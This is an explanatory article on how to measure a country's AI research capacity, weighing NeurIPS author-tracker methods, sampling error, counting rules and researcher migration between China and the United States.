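# How to Measure a Country's AI Research Capacity: Talent, Publication, Education and Hiring Data and What They Can Support

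## What research capacity is and how a measure of it can fail

A country's AI research capacity is its ability to produce new AI methods and systems. It depends on people, computing power, data, money and the institutions (universities, companies, public laboratories) that use them. Nobody can observe this ability directly. *Can Science and Technology Capacity be Measured?* (2015), an attempt to compare countries' scientific strength in general, treats such capacity as a theoretical construct. Analysts of AI face the same problem, so they infer capacity from counts of researchers, papers, patents, degrees, test scores or job advertisements. Governments and commentators cite these counts in arguments about which country is ahead in AI, and so about visas and exports of advanced chips.

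The United States and China dominate the data because AI talent, capital and research have concentrated in a few countries (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and these two released most of the notable AI models of 2025. They are also the two sides in the policy dispute, so people mostly build trackers to compare them.

### Three abilities that come apart

Discussions of AI leadership often confuse research capacity with frontier capability and diffusion capacity. Frontier capability is how good a country's best AI models are, however much research is behind them. Diffusion capacity is a country's ability to spread AI and use it across its economy and armed forces. The distinction between research capacity and frontier capability can seem pedantic in the United States, where strong research and strong models go together, but less so elsewhere.

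Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, found that India published slightly more AI papers than the United States in 2024. But India is not among the seven places in the survey's chart of where the notable models of 2025 came from. Computing power is part of the reason. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported in July 2026 that the government's IndiaAI Mission had committed roughly 34,000 to 38,000 graphics processors, the chips that train models, across all the start-ups taking part. One person it interviewed said this was far fewer than a single leading laboratory can use in one major training run. The paper count alone cannot show whether India has research capacity that it fails to turn into models or has less capacity than its papers suggest. The second is possible because chips and money are part of capacity too,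 and plenty of publishable work needs little of either.

The nearest real example of a strong model built largely by foreigners is K2 Think, from the United Arab Emirates, though it is an imperfect one. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi and the technology company G42 released this open-source system for mathematical and scientific reasoning in September 2025. MBZUAI credited its "global researchers", and Thomson Reuters' *UAE bets big on digitisation and AI in transition from fossil fuel* describes the long-term "Golden Visa" that the government uses to attract foreign talent. This suggests that many of the researchers were foreign, but it is not a count of their nationalities. K2 Think was also not the best model in the world. According to The National's *UAE’s MBZUAI launches K2 Think, a smaller AI system* (2025), the university does not claim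 that it matches the strongest systems across the board.

A small state could hire two hundred researchers from abroad, buy them enough chips, and build the best model in the world. It would then lead in frontier capability, and its research capacity would also be high while the researchers stayed. If they left, it would still have the model but could no longer make the next one.

Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* lists Norway with the Emirates, Singapore and Ireland among the countries where AI use has spread quickly without frontier model development. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) estimates that about 49 percent of working-age Norwegians used a generative AI product in early 2026. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) puts the figure for the United States at 31 percent, which ranks it 21st. Microsoft derives these numbers from its own usage data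 and adjusts them for device market share, internet access and population. They measure how many people use the tools. Diffusion capacity is closer to whether, for example, a Norwegian shipping firm has reorganised its work around them, which is harder to determine.

### Ding's case for diffusion

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has made the best-known argument for giving diffusion more weight than invention. In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024), he argues that assessments of national power put too much weight on the ability to generate novel advances. His argument concerns general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses in most industries and combine with other technologies. Electricity is the standard example, and Ding puts AI in the same class in *China's AI Implementation Gap*. Such a technology raises productivity across an economy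 only once many industries have adopted it. This takes decades and requires many engineers who can adapt the technology to each industry, and an education system that can train them. The country that gains most is therefore the one that spreads the technology most widely, which may not be the one that invented it.

His evidence is mostly historical. Germany's chemists led the world in the late nineteenth century, but the United States spread basic chemical processes and machine tools across more of its industry and pulled ahead. Ding's short essay *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024) adds the Soviet Union, the case most relevant to measurement. By 1970 the Soviet Union led the world in research spending as a share of national product, and American policymakers worried that it was producing about twice as many science PhDs as the United States. Those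 figures reflected real strength in invention but were a poor guide to the economy, because new techniques did not spread through Soviet factories. A 1969 CIA assessment found no major branch of Soviet industry where the average technology in use matched that of the United States or Western Europe.

Ding set out the full theory in a 2024 book, and reviewers raise several objections in a roundtable, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025). Daniel Drezner argues that the theory works only in hindsight, because applying it beforehand requires knowing which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. Ding replies that there are early signs, such as the number of different patent classes in which a technology's vocabulary appears. David Kang thinks population explains more. Japan was too small to overtake the United States in the 1990s,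 he argues, whereas China has four times the American population and so needs only a quarter of American output per head to match the American economy. Ding answers that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that Japan at its peak came closer to the American economy on both than China has.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask how to identify, before a technology spreads, which institutions will help it spread, without inferring them from the countries where diffusion happened. Ding concedes that he does not specify this. This matters for measuring diffusion capacity because an indicator derived from past adoption can only show that a country adopted the last technology. Wei and Solingen also ask whether AI might differ from earlier technologies by replacing workers and driving its own spread. If it does, the number of engineers would matter less than it did with electricity.

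The argument is also about productivity over decades. Ding's history is of little use to a government worried about frontier capability, such as one that fears a rival will have the most dangerous model next year.

### Stock, flow and pipeline

Research capacity of any kind includes people, who can be counted in three ways. The stock is the number of researchers in a country on a given date. The flow is the number who move in or out over a period, reported either as separate counts of arrivals and departures (gross) or as arrivals minus departures (net). The pipeline is the number of potential researchers still in education.

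Suppose a country has 10,000 AI researchers, and ignore retirements and new graduates. In one year 800 researchers arrive and 500 leave, a net flow of +300. The next year the country tightens its visa rules, only 300 arrive and 500 leave, and the net flow is −200. The stock goes from 10,000 to 10,300 and then to 10,100, so it is still higher than it was two years earlier even though the country has begun to lose researchers. The stock describes the present and results from many years of past decisions, while the flow gives an early sign of where the stock will be in a few years. Net flow can also hide a loss of experience, since it is zero when 500 experienced researchers leave and 500 new graduates arrive.

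Pipeline figures, such as school mathematics scores and computer science enrolments, are evidence about a country's future research capacity, not about who leads now. A student who starts university in 2026 and goes on to a doctorate will finish around 2035, and will add to that capacity only if they choose AI and stay in the country.

### Which country a researcher belongs to

All of these headcounts need a rule for assigning people to countries, and trackers use three. The origin rule uses the country of a person's first degree, a rough stand-in for nationality. The workplace rule uses the country where the person works, and the headquarters rule uses the employer's home country. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, which explains how the tracker counts top researchers from conference papers, records all three. In its example, a researcher who works for the Chinese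 company Tencent in the United States has the United States as the workplace country and China as the headquarters country.

Take ten invented researchers and two countries, A and B.

| Number of researchers | First degree | Workplace | Employer's headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | A | A |
| 2 | B | A | A |
| 2 | B | A | B |
| 1 | B | B | A |
| 2 | B | B | B |
| Split, A to B | 3 to 7 | 7 to 3 | 6 to 4 |

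Country B has either seven or three of the ten researchers, depending on the counting rule. The workplace and headquarters splits look similar, but the two rules place three people in different countries, and these differences mostly cancel out. If the two people who work in A for a company from B transferred to its head office, the workplace split would become 5 to 5 and the other two splits would stay the same, because only the workplace rule captures migration.

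The right rule depends on the question. Counting by origin suits questions about which education system trains researchers, counting by workplace suits questions about visas, and counting by headquarters suits questions about whose companies direct the work and own the results. The same choice arises with models. Stanford HAI credits a model to every country where at least one author's institution is located, but when it counts by organisation, it lists the work of DeepMind, a London laboratory, under its American owner, Google.

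### How a count goes wrong

Every count of research capacity omits some people or work. The Stanford survey takes its figures on AI authors and inventors from a dataset that omits China. Its publication figures cover only work in English, and about two in five of the papers for 2024 have no known country. To cover as many countries as possible, Wagner and Whetsell (2023), in *Developing an Index of National Research Capacity*, entered zero wherever a figure for research spending was missing, which they acknowledge may have erased some real spending. They also point out that good data exist mostly for countries whose standing is already well known, and are scarce for those likely to change most. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, sensibly says that missing evidence leaves a capacity unresolved and does not show that it is absent.

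Omission does less harm than one might think if it falls evenly. Let N_A and N_B be the true numbers of researchers in two countries, and c_A and c_B the share of each that a tracker picks up. The ratio it reports is

(N_A / N_B) × (c_A / c_B).

A tracker that finds 10 percent of the researchers in each of two countries gets the ratio between them right, even though its totals are far too low. The ratio is wrong if the tracker finds only one kind of researcher and that kind makes up a larger share of researchers in one country than in the other. For example, suppose countries A and B have 1,000 researchers each, but 30 percent of A's publish at selective conferences and only 15 percent of B's do, because companies in B discourage it. A tracker that counts only researchers who publish at those conferences finds 300 in A and 150 in B, so A looks twice as strong. If A's companies later stop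 publishing, A's count will fall although nobody has left.

An indicator may also stop working once it affects people's careers or budgets, because they change their behaviour to improve their numbers. MacroPolo gives this as one of its reasons for preferring conference acceptances to citations, and mentions "citation cartels", groups of authors who cite one another to raise their totals. If a ministry ties promotion to papers, researchers will publish more, and the increase will reflect the incentive as well as the research.

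A count can be complete, unbiased and honest and still measure the wrong thing. The Soviet PhD figures, for example, did not measure economic strength. National indices of AI readiness may have a similar fault. *Beyond headcount and human capital* (2026) cites work in which these indices correlate closely with wealth and quality of government, so we can't assume they add any information beyond a country's income.

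### Construct validity and predictive validity

Construct validity is whether an indicator measures what people take it to measure. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which examines a measure of how long a task AI systems can complete, defines it at the level of the whole population. The question is whether the quantity would be the right one even with perfect data, so a bigger sample can't fix a lack of construct validity. MacroPolo's handbook gives an example. For papers chosen for oral presentation at the 2022 NeurIPS machine learning conference, its staff looked up all 955 authors and treated them as a proxy for the "most elite" researchers. The complete count brought the margin of error to zero, but it doesn't show whether the most elite researchers are the ones who give talks at NeurIPS.

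Nobody can compare an indicator with capacity itself, so the tests are indirect. Wagner and Whetsell use two common ones, which check whether indicators of the same thing correlate with each other (convergent validity) and whether they correlate less with indicators of something else (divergent validity). They group research spending, patents, authors and papers as "core" capacity, and measures such as rule of law and academic freedom as its political setting, then check that the two groups separate. Correlation within a group is weak evidence without the second test, since a dozen indicators may correlate only because rich countries score well on all of them.

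An indicator has predictive validity if its value today forecasts the outcome of interest later. A claim of predictive validity has to name the outcome and the interval, because an indicator might forecast economic growth over twenty years but be useless for predicting which country will have the best model in two. Testing the claim also requires data from two dates, which studies often lack. *Beyond headcount and human capital* tests its model by leaving out one country at a time and predicting it from the rest. This shows whether a pattern holds across countries at a single date. The paper acknowledges in its limitations that the test holds out countries and not future years.

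An indicator can be a valid measure of research capacity without being a valid predictor of AI results, and vice versa. National income might predict which countries will have good AI models in ten years, although it doesn't measure research. A flawless census of AI researchers would measure the human part of research capacity very well, but it could still fail to predict which country builds the best model if one country can't get enough chips.

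## Counting top researchers from conference papers

Nobody keeps a census of AI researchers, so the headcounts that newspapers and politicians quote usually start from the author list of a single conference, Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). An analyst takes papers that NeurIPS has accepted, treats their authors as top-tier researchers, finds out where each of them studied and now works, and reports the shares by country. By this method, the share of the top tier in the United States fell from 46 percent in 2022 to 34 percent in 2025, while the share in China rose from 27 to 41 percent. China's seven-point lead in 2025 is small enough that choices about whom to count can determine which country ranks first.

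### How MacroPolo built its tracker

The Global AI Talent Tracker, launched in 2020 and updated in 2023 by MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute in the United States, established the method that later counts followed. MacroPolo drew a random sample of accepted papers, 175 of the 1,428 from NeurIPS 2019 and 186 of the 2,671 from NeurIPS 2022. It included every author on those papers, 675 people in the first round and 867 in the second. It sampled papers instead of people so that it could estimate figures for both. As a result, someone with four papers at the conference has roughly four times the chance of entering the sample as someone with one.

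The staff traced each career by hand using LinkedIn, personal websites and other public pages. For every author, they recorded the first degree, the highest graduate degree (finished or under way), the current employer, its location and its headquarters country. They also noted whether the person was still a student and whether the employer was a company or a university. If an author listed two employers, they used the email address on the paper to decide which one to count. They counted Hong Kong as part of China.

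Assigning origin by first degree can give odd results for individuals. 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a Washington Post article on AI talent, mentions Kaiming He and Fei-Fei Li. Kaiming He, who co-wrote one of the century's most cited papers, on very deep neural networks, went to Tsinghua University in Beijing and is now a professor at MIT. MacroPolo's rules give him a Chinese origin and an American workplace. Fei-Fei Li grew up in Sichuan but studied at Princeton, so her origin would be American. Some writers go further and treat the first degree as nationality. Zhang (2025), writing for a Chinese technology outlet, calls holders of Chinese first degrees "Chinese nationals".

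MacroPolo's "most elite" group consists of researchers whose papers NeurIPS chose for oral presentation. NeurIPS chose about 33 papers in 2019, or 0.5 percent of submissions, and 190 in 2022, or 1.8 percent. The number of oral papers grew more than fivefold, while the number of accepted papers did not quite double. Any change in a country's share of the group between the two years therefore mixes a real change with the effect of a looser definition.

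### The results from 2019 to 2025

According to MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), American institutions employed nearly 60 percent of top-tier authors in 2019, compared with 10.6 percent for China and 10.2 percent for Europe. China was already the largest source of these researchers. 29 percent had earned their first degree there, but most of that group had left China. For NeurIPS 2022, MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) put the share with Chinese first degrees at 47 percent. Zhang, citing the same data, gives 18 percent for American first degrees and 5 percent for Indian ones.

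MacroPolo closed in 2025. Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, took over the series and published its first edition, *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, in September 2026. The table shows all three rounds.

| Share of top-tier authors | NeurIPS 2019 | NeurIPS 2022 | NeurIPS 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% | 57% |
| Working in China | 10.6% | 27% | 41% |
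| Working in the United States | nearly 60% | 46% | 34% |

The 2019 workplace figures may not be strictly comparable with the others. MacroPolo's 2020 essay counts people employed by American institutions, and in at least one of its charts this means institutions headquartered in the United States, wherever the person worked. Some of the fall in the American figure between 2019 and 2022 could therefore come from a change in the counting rule.

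China's share of the workforce has grown since 2022 because its share of first degrees rose by 11 points and the proportion of its graduates working in China rose from 57 to 69 percent. Either change alone would have raised its share of the workforce by six or seven points.

The Economist did its own analysis of NeurIPS 2025 for *China's lead in the battle for AI talent*. It also found that about half of the authors had started out in China, up from 29 percent in 2019, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. About 37 percent worked in China. Nine of the ten universities that had trained the most authors were Chinese. 凤凰网 gives the exact share who started out in China as 51 percent, and adds that Tsinghua alone had trained 4 percent of the authors, compared with 1 percent for MIT, the leading American university.

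Two teams studied the same conference in the same year and got 51 and 57 percent for researchers' origin in China, and 37 and 41 percent for work there. The teams agree on the direction, but their figures differ by four to six points, nearly as much as Carnegie's gap between China and the United States.

A third "Version 3.0", *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, is too unreliable to use. It is a website with MacroPolo's title and a similar address, and it names no author or organisation. Its front page gives 4,622 as the number of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024, but its methodology gives the same figure as the total for three conferences with about 9,000 papers between them. That total is hard to believe, since NeurIPS 2025 alone had 25,677 authors. The site also shows China keeping a shrinking share of its graduates, whereas MacroPolo, Carnegie and The Economist all found the opposite.

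### How much could be chance

A random sample gives a slightly different answer each time someone draws it. For a share p and n independent observations, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The 95% margin of error for a share p estimated from a sample of size n is largest when p is one half, at about 0.98/√n. This gives 3.3 points for MacroPolo's 867 authors and 7 points for its 186 papers. MacroPolo reports the 7-point margin.

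The paper is the safer unit because co-authors resemble each other. A paper from a Tsinghua laboratory may add five people at Tsinghua to the sample, and these are not five independent pieces of evidence about where researchers work. Statisticians handle this by shrinking the sample to an effective size:

effective n = number of authors / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here m is the average number of authors per paper (4.7 in 2022), and ρ runs from 0, when co-authors are no more alike than randomly chosen authors, to 1, when they are identical. At ρ = 1 the effective sample is 186 and the margin is 7 points. At ρ = 0.5 the effective sample is about 306 and the margin is 5.6 points. MacroPolo's figure is therefore conservative, but only slightly if most papers have co-authors from a single country.

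The rise in Chinese first degrees easily passes this test. The share rose by 18 points, while the margin for a change between two independent samples with margins of 7 points each is √(7² + 7²), or about 10 points. The longer trend would be clearer still with a sample of 600 papers, which has a margin of 4 points. The margin for a change since 2019 would then be about 8 points, compared with a rise of 21 points from 29 percent to half.

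Comparing two countries within one sample is harder, because a researcher who moves out of one column often moves into the other. If the two shares are p₁ and p₂, the margin for the gap between them is

1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)/n).

The American workplace lead of 19 points in 2022 exceeded its margin of error of about 12 points. Suppose a sample of 600 papers in 2025 put 37 percent of authors in China and 32 percent in the United States. The margin of error for that gap would be nearly 7 points, so the five-point lead could be due to chance. MacroPolo's original sample size of 186 papers was enough to establish the American lead in 2022. With the shares that Carnegie found, the same sample size would give a margin of 12 points, so it could not have shown who led in 2025.

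Sampling error matters more for countries with small shares. India's 5 percent share in 2022 had a margin of error of about 3 points in either direction. Sampling error in that figure could therefore account for the whole 2-point drop since 2022 that Carnegie reports as a sign that India is faltering.

### Larger counts and the people they miss

Counting every paper avoids sampling error. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, reproduces a chart credited to The Economist and to Paper Copilot, a site that compiles conference statistics. The chart assigns each NeurIPS paper to the country where its first author works, which gives China 2,152 papers and the United States 1,810. Its title refers to "top AI researchers", but it counts only first authors, so a paper with a first author in Shanghai and nine co-authors in California counts as wholly Chinese.

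Each country's share depends on which of two totals is used. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* gives 5,290 accepted papers, while Carnegie gives 5,823, probably because it includes the smaller tracks for datasets and opinion papers. China has 41 percent of the smaller total and the United States has 34 percent. With the larger total, China has 37 percent and the United States has 31 percent. China's count is 1.19 times the American one under either total.

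Carnegie's sample covers 10,280 people, about 40 percent of the 25,677 authors, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). The sample was not drawn at random, so it doesn't have the margin of error of under one percentage point that a random sample of this size would have. The data came from OpenReview, the platform that NeurIPS uses for submissions, where researchers enter their own career histories. Stan (2026) writes in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that the study followed those with full histories, from first degree to current employer, and that the team used AI coding tools with human checks.

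The comparison could be skewed if people in one country fill in their profiles more completely. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives Carnegie's shares as 40.6 percent for China and 34.2 percent for the United States, a ratio of 1.19. If the two countries had equal numbers of these researchers, Carnegie would still have found this lead by tracing 44 percent of the authors in China but only 37 percent of those in the United States.

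There is a hint of uneven coverage in the institutional rankings. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for AI World, a project that maps the AI industry, counted the institutions on every accepted NeurIPS 2025 paper. It ranked Tsinghua first and Google second, whereas Carnegie ranked Peking University first, Tsinghua second and the South Korean university KAIST third. Google may be lower in Carnegie's ranking because its staff leave their profiles incomplete, or simply because Carnegie counted people and AI World counted appearances on papers.

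The first-author count doesn't depend on anyone's career history, yet it gives the same ratio of 1.19, so missing profiles are unlikely to explain China's lead. The lead looks real but modest, though it describes only who wrote the papers at NeurIPS 2025.

China's lead over the United States among NeurIPS authors, 41 percent to 34, may not be a lead in working researchers, because many of the authors are students. City AM reports that nearly half of AI researchers in China are still in education, compared with about 30 percent in the West. Those proportions may not hold among NeurIPS authors, and "the West" is broader than the United States. If they did hold, removing students would cut China's figure to about 21 and America's to about 24, putting the United States ahead. Students do a great deal of machine learning research, so there is a good case for counting them. But a doctoral student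 with one accepted paper counts the same as the head of a laboratory, and readers of these charts tend to picture laboratory heads.

### How selective the top tier is

MacroPolo describes NeurIPS authors as roughly the top 20 percent of AI researchers, based on the conference's acceptance rate, which was 21.6 percent in 2019 and 25.6 percent in 2022. But that rate is a share of submitted papers, so it doesn't account for researchers who never submitted one, or for those who submitted several and needed only one acceptance.

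The NeurIPS acceptance rate has barely changed, and in 2025 the conference accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions, or 24.5 percent. The number of accepted papers has grown much more, from 1,428 in 2019 to 7,896 in the main track for 2026. *NeurIPS 2026* (Sokolov and Kogan, 2026), a guide to the conference for the cloud company Nebius, gives the 2026 figure. A top tier defined by NeurIPS acceptance is therefore about as selective as before among people who submit, but much looser if "top" means a group of leading researchers of roughly fixed size. To get a tier as small as the one in 2019, an analyst would have to keep only the best 27 percent of the papers accepted in 2025.

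The choice affects the comparison because China's share has been smaller at the very top. The tracker's forerunner, which used NeurIPS 2018, found that Chinese-born researchers did about 9 percent of the most elite work and about 25 percent in the wider tier (MacroPolo, 2019). In 2022 the most elite group still worked in the United States far more than in any other country. Some of China's rise in the wider tier could therefore come from the conference accepting more papers in the range where Chinese researchers were already strong. That is a reason to check the trend against a fixed number of papers, chosen by reviewers' scores for example, before treating all of it as growth at the frontier.

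### Jensen Huang's "half"

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has said that half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese. The closest match in the data is MacroPolo's figure of 47 percent for 2022, which covers only top researchers and is based on where they were educated, not their nationality. A New York Times story, which ran on WRAL TechWire as *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S*, described China as generating almost half of the world's top AI researchers.

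If he meant top-tier authors who earned their first degree in China, he was about right for 2022, though "half" would be a little low for 2025, when the figures were 51 and 57 percent. If he meant people who work in China, the share at NeurIPS is closer to two fifths.

If Huang's claim is taken literally, as covering all AI researchers, testing it requires a different kind of count. Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* (2025) reports 30,000 AI researchers in China in 2024. 凤凰网 cites a figure of 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States from Digital Science, a research-data company. The two totals for China probably differ more because of how a researcher is defined than because of hiring. The Economist found more active AI researchers in China than in America, Britain and Europe combined. That would put more than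 half of the researchers in those four places in China, but it leaves out countries such as India, South Korea, Japan and Canada. These counts don't break researchers down by nationality or include Chinese researchers who work abroad. The literal claim may well be true, but the conference data can't establish it.

Reports citing the same tracker can give very different figures. MIT Technology Review's *Four things you need to know about China's AI talent pool* (2024) put researchers from China at over a quarter of the world's top experts, while the Times put them at almost half, probably because one used a narrower tier than the other. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (January 2025) stated that the United States still produced a larger share of top AI researchers. That is hard to reconcile with 47 percent for China and 18 percent for the United States, unless "produced" refers to graduate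 training, since many people with Chinese first degrees go on to an American doctorate.

Chinese social media users made a similar mistake in 2026, when they took two charts, one of first authors and one of MacroPolo's 47 percent figure, as proof that China had overtaken America in AI altogether. 虎嗅网's *中国AI真的超过美国了吗？* ("Has Chinese AI Really Surpassed America's?", 2026), an essay on a Chinese business site, points out that the first chart shows where lead authors work and the second shows where researchers studied. The essay seems right to accept the trend in both charts but reject the conclusion.

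### Reasons to publish and reasons not to

Differences in how readily researchers submit papers to conferences can also skew these counts. The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), an influential national body, treats papers at leading conferences as academic achievements when it evaluates scientists. Researchers in China therefore have a career reason to submit work that a colleague elsewhere might only post online.

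Companies that compete on their models have a reason to keep their training methods secret, and researchers who don't publish aren't counted. This can happen in both countries, and a list of authors can't show how many people are missing from each.

A small difference in publishing habits could account for China's lead at NeurIPS 2025, where its count is 1.19 times the American one. If promotion rules in China and company secrecy in the United States made Chinese-based researchers a fifth more likely to publish there than equally good American-based ones, the two countries would have about the same number of researchers at that level. The larger shifts in the table are harder to explain this way, because publishing habits would have had to change drastically in both countries to account for China's rise from 10.6 to 41 percent in six years.

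### The 2026 sanctions dispute

A conference's author list can easily change for reasons unrelated to talent. On 23 March 2026 the NeurIPS Foundation, which is based in San Diego, published a handbook for that year's conference. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that the handbook's rules barred the foundation from providing "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing organisations under American sanctions. The handbook linked to a broad US government database that included dozens of Chinese entities. The Wire China reported that the ban effectively shut out companies such as Huawei and SenseTime.

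CAST and the China Computer Federation quickly withdrew funding for Chinese scientists applying to attend and called for a boycott, and some researchers turned down invitations to help run the review process. The organisers reversed the rule after four days. NeurIPS (2026) explained that the link covered far more restrictions than the conference had to follow, blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, and apologised. According to The Wire China, the organisers had meant to apply only a list aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups.

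In April CAST still refused to count papers accepted at NeurIPS 2026 as achievements when assessing its scientists. One researcher at a Chinese university told The Wire China that he had not decided whether to submit. Another, who had served as an area chair (a senior organiser of peer review) at earlier conferences, said that many of his peers had decided against it because they feared a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. CAST and other national bodies had meanwhile approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences about making those conferences more competitive.

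In the 2025 figures, China leads the United States by 40.6 percent to 34.2 percent. A tracker that relied on NeurIPS would show that lead disappearing if about one in six of the authors working in China sent their papers elsewhere, even though nobody had changed jobs or moved country.

NeurIPS 2026 had 7,896 main-track papers, 49 percent more than in 2025, so any boycott was too small to stop the conference from growing. The total does not show how many Chinese researchers stayed away, because submissions from elsewhere could have filled the gap. If China's share of NeurIPS 2026 turns out lower than in 2025, the author list alone will not show whether China has fewer top researchers or whether fewer of them wanted a NeurIPS paper that year.

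### Checking against other conferences

As a check, a tracker could sample from two other large machine learning conferences alongside NeurIPS. According to Sokolov and Kogan, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) accepted 6,352 papers in 2026 and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) accepted 5,355. A tracker that used all three would depend less on the politics of any one, and a sudden fall at NeurIPS alone would stand out.

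Dmytro Lopushanskyy, a computer scientist in Seattle, analysed the more than 5,000 papers accepted at ICLR 2026, and Xin reported the results in the South China Morning Post article *'Basically a Chinese racket'*. Among the 50 institutions that contributed most, mainland China accounted for about 44 percent and the United States for about 32 percent. Tsinghua had 332 papers, roughly twice as many as Stanford, Carnegie Mellon or MIT.

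The 12-point lead is wider than the one at NeurIPS 2025, but the two figures measure different things. Lopushanskyy counted Hong Kong separately, at 7.7 percent, whereas MacroPolo counted it as part of China. Under MacroPolo's rule, China would have about 52 percent, as some social media users pointed out. The percentages cover only the top 50 institutions, however, so they don't show that China contributed more than half of all the papers at the conference, as those users concluded. Such a list favors a country whose papers come from a few very large universities over one with the same number of papers spread across a hundred smaller ones.

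## Tracking who stays, leaves and arrives

The conference counts show where top-tier authors worked in 2019, 2022 and 2025, but each count covers a different set of people. If the share working in China rises between two counts, researchers may have moved to China, or new researchers may have started their careers there and stayed. To tell these apart, an analyst has to pick a group at one date and look up the same people later. This gives a stay rate, but only for the original group.

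### A hundred researchers, six years later

MacroPolo's 2019 sample included 100 authors who had a Chinese first degree and were doing research at American institutions. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced all of them for the Carnegie Endowment. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were at institutions in other countries.

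A sample of 100 leaves room for chance. The margin-of-error formula for conference shares works badly when a share is close to 100 percent and the sample is small. A better one, known as the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 0.87, n = 100 and z = 1.96, the 95 percent Wilson interval runs from about 79 to 92 percent. It should probably be a little wider, because some of the 100 people may have written papers together and made similar choices.

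Even the bottom of that range is high for a period in which the US government restricted student visas, prosecuted Chinese-born academics in cases that often collapsed, and closed the border during the pandemic. Those who stayed have also moved into senior posts. Forty-one work for American companies, more than half at the seven largest technology firms, and 40 are professors. Only six are still finishing a doctorate or working as postdocs.

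The ten who went to China are an unusually strong group. Two founded start-ups, two took leadership roles at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and in 2023 set up Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models, but his departure lowers the stay rate by only one percentage point.

The follow-up leaves out anyone who had gone home by 2019 and anyone who arrived in 2020 and left in 2024. Most importantly, it leaves out everyone who might once have gone to the United States for a doctorate but stayed in China. Sheehan and Zhuang would still have found 87 of their hundred researchers in the United States even if no Chinese student had moved there after 2019. They make much the same point, and warn that the United States seems to be keeping the researchers it has while attracting fewer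 new ones.

Sheehan and Zhuang classify people by institution, so the 87 researchers counted as "still there" could include someone who moved from Seattle to Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing.

### Why the snapshots moved so much more

In the 2019 sample, 37 percent of the authors with Chinese first degrees were at Chinese institutions and 56 percent were at American ones. By 2025, the share in China had reached 69 percent by Carnegie's count. The Economist's separate analysis put the 2025 share at nearly 70 percent, more than double the share in 2019, according to City AM.

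The share in China rose by about 32 percentage points in six years, although only one in ten of the researchers who were in America went back. The share could rise this much because most of the 2025 authors were not yet publishing at NeurIPS in 2019.

Suppose the 2019 group consists of 180 people with Chinese first degrees, 67 of them in China, 100 in America and 13 elsewhere. These numbers match the percentages above. Ten of the hundred then move to China, and nobody else moves. The group now has 77 people in China, or 43 percent. Suppose also that this group makes up a tenth of the Chinese-educated authors at NeurIPS 2025. If x is the percentage of the newer authors who work in China, then

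0.1 × 43 + 0.9 × x = 69, so x ≈ 72.

About 72 percent of the newer authors would be in China, roughly twice the 2019 share. The ten returns would account for only 0.6 points of the 32-point rise. If the older group made up a fifth of the authors instead of a tenth, the returns would account for 1.1 points. Either way, nearly all of the rise comes from people who entered the field later.

Some of those newer authors never left China, and others studied abroad and came back. City AM's summary of The Economist's data allows a rough estimate of the split. Of every 100 Chinese graduates, about 60 continued their studies in China, and 69 or 70 now work there. If all 60 stayed to work, the other nine or ten must come from the remaining 40, which suggests that about a quarter of those 40 returned. The true return rate would be lower if some of the 40 took a job in China straight after their first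 degree, and higher if some of the 60 emigrated.

A return rate of a quarter would be well above the one in ten that Sheehan and Zhuang found, but the two rates cover different groups. The first includes people who went home at any time, even right after graduation. Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up begins with people who were still in America in 2019, so it leaves out those who had already gone home.

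Company secrecy also affects the snapshots. Nearly half of the 87 stayers now work for companies, so some have probably disappeared from the 2025 author list without leaving California.

Sampling researchers at their destination is worse. The Hoover Institution (2026) found that most of the US-trained authors on papers by the Chinese company DeepSeek had returned to China, but a list of one Chinese company's authors was almost certain to show this because it leaves out most of those who stayed in the United States.

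For science as a whole, a Stanford study of 1.2 million scholars counted 31 scientists returning to China in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022, according to Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US*. The study defined a returnee as an ethnically Chinese scientist whose affiliation changes from an overseas institution to one in China. These are gross flows, and they would grow even at a constant return rate because the number of Chinese scientists abroad has grown. That number is unlikely to have grown forty-five-fold, though, so the return rate has probably risen too.

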